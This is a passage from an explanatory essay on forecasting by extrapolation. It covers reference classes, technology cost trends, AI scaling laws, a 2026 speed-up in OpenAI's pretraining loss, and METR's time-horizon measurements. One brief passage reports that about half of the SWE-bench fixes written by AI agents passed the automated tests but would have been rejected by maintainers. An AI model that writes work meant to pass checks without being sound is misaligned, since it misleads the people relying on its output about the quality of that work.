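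But Yudkowsky's test is too strict if it means that only nearly identical cases count. The rail projects behind the Edinburgh estimate included metros and high-speed lines, which are unlike a tram, but the class was still useful because the planners all faced similar temptations to underestimate the cost. *In defense of the outside view* takes a middle position by treating the outside view as an argument from typicality. If all we know about Barack Obama is that he is a man with that name, we should predict that he won't become president. That estimate should change once someone shows how he stands out from other people, but not if they merely insist that he is special.

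Yudkowsky's complaint that people can choose a class to fit their conclusion is harder to answer. Forecasters can reduce the problem by picking the class before they look up its frequency, or by using several classes and reporting how much the resulting estimates differ. Neither helps much if everyone already knows roughly what estimate each class will give, as they did in this dispute.

Some of the confusion comes from the term "outside view". Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), written before "AI 2027", lists methods that people had called the outside view in conversation. They included comparing a case with a reference class, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. One model of when advanced AI would arrive had been called both an inside and an outside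 view. Kokotajlo thinks each method has its uses, but the evidence from psychology and forecasting tournaments was about reference classes, and people trusted the other methods more because they shared the name. He also separates reference classes from analogies, which rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Hanson's four jumps are closer to an analogy. Kokotajlo recommends that people stop saying "inside view" and "outside view" and name the method they are using.

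One reviewer of the post objected that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that remembering the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own judgements. Another reader saw a difference between the two lists, because methods called "outside" mostly look for patterns and methods called "inside" mostly look for mechanisms. Kokotajlo replied to the reviewer that they disagreed about what happens in practice, and that a milder rule would also be sensible. The milder rule is probably enough for judging a forecast. A claim that "the outside view gives 10%" can't be checked until the speaker says which cases it counts and how many there are.

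### Past extrapolations as a reference class

When we want to know whether to trust a method, the natural reference class is earlier extrapolations of the same kind that went equally far beyond their data. For trends in technology, researchers can produce thousands of these by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available by some past year, forecasting later years, and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

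Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors. They had between 10 and 39 years of inflation-adjusted unit costs for each technology. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. In Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. The other formulas used yearly production or combined several of these ideas. Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law was close behind, mainly because production usually grew exponentially, which makes the two laws almost equivalent. One combined formula fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they left it out of the final comparison.

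The error is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual cost. Its square root started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 for each year ahead. Ten years ahead, the square root is 0.42 and the error is about 0.18, so a typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5 (10 to the power of 0.18). Twenty years ahead, the factor was about 2.8.

Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Someone extending a trend should therefore worry less about which of these formulas to use than about which past technologies resemble the one they are forecasting. Nagy and colleagues assume that all technologies are drawn from one population, which is the condition Yudkowsky sets for predicting a new case from past ones. They have some evidence for this: the errors of 61 of the 62 technologies fell within the range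 that a single bell-shaped population would produce 95% of the time.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived how the error should grow. Suppose the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks have a standard deviation of K. The forecaster estimates the constant by averaging m past changes, then forecasts τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, then

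variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks in the coming τ years. The second comes from the small error that past shocks caused in the estimated slope, which repeats in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the history, but the slope error accounts for three quarters of the variance when the horizon is three times as long as the history. The paper also gives a version for shocks that are correlated from one year to the next. After Farmer and Lafond scaled each error by the size the formula predicted, errors from different technologies and horizons followed nearly the same distribution.

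They tested this on 53 of the 66 technologies in their database, dropping the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record. That makes sense for a study of how technologies improve, but a forecaster halfway through the record couldn't have known which trends would fade. Nagy and colleagues have a milder version of the same problem, because they included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data, so any that disappeared sooner are missing. Both studies therefore probably make extrapolation look somewhat safer than it is for a newly noticed trend.

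### Ten more years of a ten-year trend

Suppose a new type of battery costs 100 per unit, and the cost has fallen by about 10% a year for ten years. At that rate, it would be about 35 in another ten years. How likely is the actual cost to be within a factor of 1.5 of 35, or between about 23 and 52?

| Reference class | Typical error ten years ahead | Chance of 23 to 52 |
|---|---|---|
| The battery's own past ten years | Factor of about 1.2 | 93% |
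| The 62 technologies | Factor of 1.5 | About 50% |
| Solar electricity | Factor of about 1.9 | About a third |

For the battery's own record, suppose its yearly changes had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (K = 0.05). With m and τ both at 10, the formula gives a variance of 0.05, and 93% of a bell curve with that variance falls in the range. The 50% comes from applying Nagy and colleagues' typical error directly. The last figure comes from their forecast, based on data up to 2009, of the cost of electricity from solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of 2, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about 5.

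Each class is defensible. The battery's own record is the most specific, but it contains no example of what happens when a ten-year trend breaks. A trend that stays smooth for a decade is also more likely to attract attention, so some of the smoothness is probably luck, as is some of a top forecaster's score. Solar panels, like batteries, are factory-made energy equipment, but they are one technology, and an optimist could respond with aluminium or beer, whose costs were among the easiest to forecast. With classes this small, each side can easily keep proposing ones that favour its view. A sceptic might add curve-fitting forecasts of world oil output, most of which put the peak too early. It would be fair to reply that those forecast the turning point of a finite resource and the battery forecast doesn't.

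A better way to choose is to find out which features of a trend have made past forecasts more accurate. The forecaster could search the 62 technologies for decades as smooth as the battery's and see how the next ten years turned out. Suppose there are 12 such cases, from 12 different technologies, and 8 of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5. That gives 67%, from the narrowest class with usable statistics, as Reichenbach advised. But 12 cases leave a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The full set of technologies is a larger but looser class, and one can combine the two by treating its 50% as if it were another 10 cases, 5 of them successes:

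(8 + 5) / (12 + 10) = 59%

The 10 is a judgement. It should be higher if smoothness has made little difference to accuracy in general, and lower if smooth trends have clearly been easier to extend.

Project planners face the same trade-off. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which forecasts improved as researchers matched projects on more features, but became less reliable as the classes shrank. Others have tried giving more weight to the most similar cases, or starting from the reference class and updating it with a detailed model of the project. In simulated decisions, combining the class and the model produced smaller errors than using either alone. The British government has also collected more cases, and its *Peer review of optimism bias research report* describes an update that adds data from more than 6,500 projects.

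Specific facts about the battery can still outweigh all of these classes. If the metals in each unit cost 60, and neither their price nor the design is likely to change, the cost won't fall to 52, however often other trends have continued.

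## Scaling laws: extrapolating AI training loss

Companies that build large language models have to forecast how good a model will be before they pay to train it. The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it is too expensive to compare designs by training each one at full size. Researchers instead train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and use it to predict how well a model hundreds or thousands of times larger will perform. These predictions go far beyond the range of the data, where the cyclone models failed, but scaling laws have passed some difficult tests.

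### Predicting a large model from small ones

Most scaling laws predict pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" 20%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all tokens in a test text. A loss of 0.9 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41%.

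The simplest scaling law relates the loss L to the compute C, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run:

L = a × C⁻ᵇ

Researchers choose the constants a and b to fit the small models' losses. If b is 0.05, using ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

Suppose three small models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have losses of 4.00, 3.57 and 3.18. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, so the scaling exponent b is 0.05, and a model with 10,000 units should have a loss of 2.52. The absolute gains shrink, from 0.43 for the first tenfold increase to 0.35 for the third. A company that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year and changes nothing else should see its loss fall by a little less each year.

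The choice of formula matters more the further one extrapolates. No model can predict text perfectly, so researchers often add a constant for the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The formula L = 1 + 3 × C^(−0.07) fits the same three small models to within 0.02, but at a million units it gives a loss of 2.14, while the simple formula gives 2.00. Someone with only the small models would have trouble telling which formula was right.

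### Three tests

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, in a wide range of sizes. Loss followed a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, over a 100-million-fold range of compute. Later that year OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about a hundred times more compute than that trend covered. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues reported that the loss departed from the power law only slightly, if at all.

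This result is much better than that of the cyclone models, perhaps partly because only compute had become more extreme. GPT-3 used far more of it than its predecessors, but like them it was a transformer that the same company trained with similar methods to predict similar text.

The 2020 paper also gave a rule for dividing training compute between model size and training data. Compute is roughly proportional to the model's size (its number of adjustable parameters) multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. Under this rule, the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a company with a hundred times more compute should make its model about 29 times larger and train it on about 3.5 times more text.

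In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found a different rule, in which model size and training data should grow about equally. A hundred times more compute should therefore go toward a model about ten times larger, trained on about ten times more data. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It was clearly better than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had used about the same compute for four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the text.

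Two years later, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues explained why the rules differed in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 rule, then corrected the causes of the discrepancy one at a time. The 2020 calculation had left out the computation in the network's last layer, which is a large share of the total in small models but negligible in large ones. The training runs had also begun with a fixed warm-up period that was too long for the shortest runs, and some settings that suited large models did not suit small ones. With these three corrections, they got nearly the same rule as Hoffmann and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the rules differed because the two teams reduced the size of each adjustment differently during training, but that turned out not to be essential.

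These errors were largest in the smallest models, so they tilted the fitted line, and the mistake grew as the line was extrapolated further. For ten thousand times more compute, the 2020 rule gives a model more than eight times as large as the 2022 rule does.

Both papers could fit their own data well, and the 2020 law predicted GPT-3's loss correctly. But GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on only about 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. A scaling law fitted to one combination of design, data and training settings can accurately predict how that combination will do at a larger scale, but this doesn't mean the combination is a good one.

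The third test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), was to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained by the same method with up to 10,000 times less compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI had worked to make this possible. The report describes "building a deep learning stack that scales predictably" as a large focus of the project. The company could make the large case resemble the small ones, as the designers of the American radio auctions did when they copied the conditions of their experiments. Most forecasters can't do that. The test is also a single prediction that the company chose to publish, and the report leaves out many of the details an outsider would need to repeat it. But a company that regularly got such forecasts wrong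 would waste a great deal of money, which is some reason to believe the success wasn't a fluke.

### Seven times faster

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 onwards, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki (2026), its chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), on overfeed.news, lists losses including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

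METR fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded OpenAI's newest internal model.

Anyone who had extended the old trend at the start of 2026 would have been badly wrong, even with more than three years of data. The size of the change is uncertain because the steep trend is based on models from less than a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's later range as roughly four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend.

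Some of the break could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the figures might not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model gives the word "chocolate" a 25% chance. If the tokenizer treats the word as one token, the loss is 1.39. If it cuts the word into "choco" and "late", the model might give "choco" 25% and "late" 100%, for an average loss of 0.69 per token, although it predicted the word equally well. Newer tokenizers tend to have longer tokens, so an uncorrected switch would make a new model look worse than it was. That could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later fall look more abrupt.

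The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test sample is small. Another objection is that recent models train on more code, which would improve their scores on code specifically. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) measured the loss of 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web text and a third mixture, after adjusting for their tokenizers. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, which makes the extra code less likely to explain much, though none of the 19 models were OpenAI's.

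### Why the trend could break while the law held

A scaling law relates loss to compute for a fixed training recipe, whereas OpenAI's curve shows loss over time. The two are connected only through what the company did each year, including how much it spent on each model and which algorithms and data it used.

A forecaster can account for both compute and better training recipes by treating a better recipe as extra compute. If a new recipe reaches the same loss as the old one with a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient. Loss then depends on effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by efficiency.

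Three estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency are close together, but their agreement may be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed halves about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year, along with a guess of about 4 times from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 times from a study of openly available models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of the assumptions could change the result by nearly a factor of ten.

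Two hypothetical companies start with a loss of 0.90 and an exponent of 0.05. Both triple their training efficiency every year and have ten times more compute after two years. The first trains a new model every year with all its compute and improvements, so its loss falls to 0.80 and then to 0.72. The second can't get a larger training run to work in the first year, so it releases models like its old ones and its loss stays at 0.90. In the second year it solves the problem, applies two years of improvements and all the extra compute at once, and its loss drops to 0.72. The same scaling law held for both companies, but someone who fitted a line to the second company's releases would have seen no progress and then a sudden burst.

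OpenAI's curve looks somewhat like the second company's. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but had a similar loss. Over that period the company's models improved mostly through later stages of training, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out, and through the shift to models that reason at length before answering. The exception to the flat loss was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was similar to the later GPT-5.5's. So even release order is only a rough guide to how much compute went into a model. A company can also use a more efficient recipe to train a cheaper model to the same loss, so the curve stays flat even though its methods have improved.

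If the exponent of 0.05 applied to OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.90 at the old rate of 0.022 a year would correspond to 1.6 times as much effective compute each year, and the new rate of 0.156 to about 45 times as much. With an exponent of 0.1, the figures would be about 1.3 and 7. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show which exponent is closer. With either one, the old rate is lower than one would expect from a tripling of efficiency alone, so the slow fall before 2026 needs explaining as well as the faster one in 2026.

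### Delayed research or faster research

One explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the LessWrong forum, argues that most of the jump follows from what was already public. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had unused compute to apply. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, while outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for one or two further increases in scale. gw doesn't insist that this explanation is right but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

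The main alternative explanation is that research has become faster, perhaps because AI now does a large part of it. METR's estimate that AI had helped roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic gives this some support. But that estimate is for a different company, and a doubling is much smaller than a factor of seven. Faster research could therefore explain part of the break at OpenAI without explaining most of it.

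Anthropic's loss curve helps compare the explanations, because a backlog at OpenAI shouldn't affect Anthropic, but better AI assistance would probably help both companies. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and later a co-founder of Anthropic, published the curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR says part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

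That is roughly what one would expect if both explanations were partly true, with some general acceleration and an extra jump at OpenAI as it caught up. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only two companies, and they measured loss on different data, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

The explanations differ more in what they imply for the future. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone. If AI has made research permanently faster, the steep trend could continue or become steeper. Pachocki thought an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, and expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, but would take almost three years at the old one. However, a given loss may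 not bring the expected abilities, and broader measures of ability showed no matching break in early 2026.

Extending a straight line through past losses doesn't show which rate to use. Raschka would have liked to see OpenAI's results plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the models up to GPT-5.2 and the later ones fell along one line on that plot, the extra compute would explain the break. If the later models lay well below the line, OpenAI must have found a better training recipe, but the plot wouldn't show whether it came from two years of patient work or a few months of automated research.

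### Improvements that appear only at large scale

One weakness of treating a better recipe as extra compute is that the size of the improvement can depend on how much compute there is. Researchers call an algorithm scale-dependent if its benefit grows with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times more compute.

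An improvement of this kind can look harmful at first. Suppose the old recipe has a loss of 4 × C^(−0.05) and a new one has 4.2 × C^(−0.06). With one unit of compute, the new recipe's loss is 5% higher. The two are equal at about 130 units. At 10,000 units the new recipe's loss is 4% lower, and the old recipe would need 2.4 times as much compute to match it. A researcher who tested both at 1, 10 and 100 units would find the new recipe worse every time, but the gap would narrow at each step, which is more informative than the ranking.

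*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested whether the gains from past innovations depended on scale, and found that most of the innovations gave small gains that didn't. Together these gave less than a tenfold improvement, under 10% of the total when extrapolated to 2025. According to the *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, most of the gain in pretraining efficiency over the past decade came from scale-dependent innovations, so some of what looks like better algorithms may be the result of larger training runs. This would also make a backlog more powerful, because a company that can't scale up gets little from its scale-dependent discoveries until a large run works, and then gets a lot from them all at once.

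Small experiments can also mislead in the other direction, by exaggerating gains that fade as models grow. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public model recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss can't be compared fairly between models trained on different text. At their largest scale, six years of better data were equivalent to 12 times more compute, and six years of better recipes to 3.7 times more.

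But their largest runs used less than a millionth of the compute of today's largest models. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection of text helps a small model most, because it has little capacity to waste on low-quality text. A large model has capacity to spare and may do better with more text of lower average quality. Much of the research on model design has also kept very large training runs from breaking down, and an experiment whose runs wouldn't have broken down anyway can't measure that benefit. The ratio of 12 to 3.7 could therefore be much lower at full scale, or even reversed.

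In their discussion, they also note that scaling laws depend on having enough fresh text. Under the 2022 rule, a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text, and the supply of text on the internet is limited. Companies already use large amounts of AI-written text. If that turns out to be a poor substitute, loss will stop following a law fitted to models that always had enough fresh text. Hubbert's curve similarly depended on imports, which no one had to think about while they were available.

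Small experiments are still useful. Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, came out of a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, and was later used to train two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. To check whether an idea's benefit depends on scale, researchers can test it at several scales and look at the trend, which takes more compute than a single small test but far less than a failed full-sized run.

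The problem is harder for forecasts about a future in which compute stops growing. Some researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. In many models, the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The available estimates of r come from years when training compute was growing quickly, and scale-dependent algorithms make efficiency growth look faster than it would have been with constant compute.

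Davidson again uses invented numbers to show how much the result depends on the method of measurement. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵, and its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, which makes the new methods about 3.3 times as efficient. To measure the gain without the extra compute, the company should also train a model with the new methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient. If research effort doubled over the year, r is ln 3.3 / ln 2, or about 1.7, by the first calculation and about 1.3 by the second. Both are above 1, so progress accelerates either way in this example.

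The bias would matter much more if companies compared their methods over longer periods. If a year's only progress were an algorithm 1.1 times as efficient at the scale where researchers discovered it, and the company measured its value only after compute had grown a thousandfold and the gain had risen to 4 times, r would appear to be 2 when it was really about 0.14. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the bias small, and has asked them to publish the figures that would let outsiders check this.

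## From one benchmark to AI ability in general

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, but most people want to know what work AI can do. Benchmarks come closer, because they count how many tasks a model gets right. Forecasting from benchmark scores still relies on a proxy, as when a teacher uses a spelling test to predict how well a pupil will write.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

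METR tries to shorten that step by measuring AI ability in units of human work. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in programming and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour one is to make a trading tool run 30 times faster.

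They timed professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours, and had each AI model try every task about eight times. Then they fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%, so the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. A model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is typically four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, h. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a model with a two-hour 50% horizon will succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour ones.

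Time horizons are averages over many tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person.

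The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.4-fold a year. They suspected that growth had been faster since 2024 but had only seven models to judge by. The speed-up became clear when METR enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026 and found a doubling about every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

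### The trend line's own track record

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) tested the trend line as a forecaster by fitting it to earlier models and checking it against eight later ones. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. The paper then extended the more recent trend, using models released up to April 2026. This gave a forecast that AI would reach a work-week horizon around December 2026, which was about right.

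In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by December. Cotra's median was 24 hours, to allow for faster recent growth, and the 80th percentile was 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure was about 40 hours, which matches the 80th percentile of the January forecast and is well short of the March guess. The comparison is rough because newer models may score higher and the tasks have changed.

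The March guess rested partly on a very noisy measurement, as Cotra acknowledged. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the tasks took people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks in a test, the test can no longer show how much better the next model is. Human times for the longest tasks are also more often guesses, because timing people for days is expensive. METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks, and its *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged version as nearly saturated. The November update eased this problem with longer tasks, though *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these abilities as increasingly hard to measure.

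Forecasts of ever-faster growth have also missed. In August 2025, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The accelerating curve associated with "AI 2027" put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year, according to a reply to tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. The best model in December, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). At the usual ratio between the two horizons, its 80% horizon would have been about an hour.

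### How much depends on the modelling

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as its exact length, which ignores people who gave up and the uncertainty from having only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for both. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error shifts every model's horizon by about the same factor, so it doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if more skilled people had attempted METR's harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

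A time horizon depends heavily on whose time METR counts. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI on changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A two-hour horizon measured against contractors could therefore equal 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. METR's tasks give people and AI the same instructions and little background, so METR compares a horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do, not to what someone who knows the project well could do.

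Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most leading models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, so part of the speed-up in 2024 may be an artifact of measuring ability in human time. Horizons have since grown from under two hours to about a week, which is above that range.

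Task length may also mean something different for long tasks. Cotra notes that few tasks are a year long in the way that fixing one bug is an hour long, because people can usually split a long project into shorter pieces. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks and also divide up the work, a team of AI agents might keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, partly because dividing up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task. Even so, doubling from one month to two may be a very different achievement from doubling from one hour to two, and nobody has yet compared these doublings on the same kind of work.

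### Tasks that a computer can't mark

METR lists three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate jobs. The horizon compares AI with people who lack background knowledge. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI agents on fixing software bugs, counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes written by recent AI agents. METR adds that better instructions or human feedback might make the agents more useful than this suggests.

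METR also tried to measure real use directly with a randomised trial. It found that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, even though the best models of the time could do programming tasks of about an hour. Later data suggested that newer models speed developers up, but the trial had become hard to interpret because some developers refused to take part or held back work they expected AI to make faster. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the measured one.

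A forecast for other tasks depends on whether AI is behind on them by a constant factor or is improving more slowly. If the horizon on some kind of work is 100 times shorter than on METR's tasks but doubles just as often, that work is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at 3.6 months each. If the horizon doubles half as often, the gap widens every year, and the software trend is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do that work.

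Most of the evidence on rates of improvement supports extrapolation. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues scored their own tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. A computer could mark all of these tasks, so even the messier ones were only somewhat messy.

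In November 2026 METR added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised and called for much more work of this kind. The results show that AI is behind on judgement, but a single round of testing can't show how quickly it is catching up.

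### Combining many benchmarks

Another way to get beyond one benchmark is to combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains how Epoch AI calculates it. The statistical model resembles METR's model for time horizons, but it estimates a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' results, while METR uses the time humans take. A benchmark counts as hard if only strong models do well on it, and a model counts as strong if it does well on hard benchmarks, so the calculation has to estimate difficulty and ability together. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to these two. Points on this scale can't be converted into hours or money, and the step from 130 to 140 may not be as useful as the step from 140 to 150.

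Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the ECI with METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a coding test. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later models' results. Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two separate straight lines described this progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

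WeirdML showed no acceleration, and one straight line fitted it best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions AI companies have recently trained for. Epoch points out that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and whatever led to success is strengthened. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are hard to check.

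The exception is weak evidence by itself, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models and might have missed a change. But the three that agree are also weaker evidence than they seem. If companies trained hard on checkable tasks, progress on all three would speed up, whether or not AI had become better at anything else.

### When loss and ability disagree

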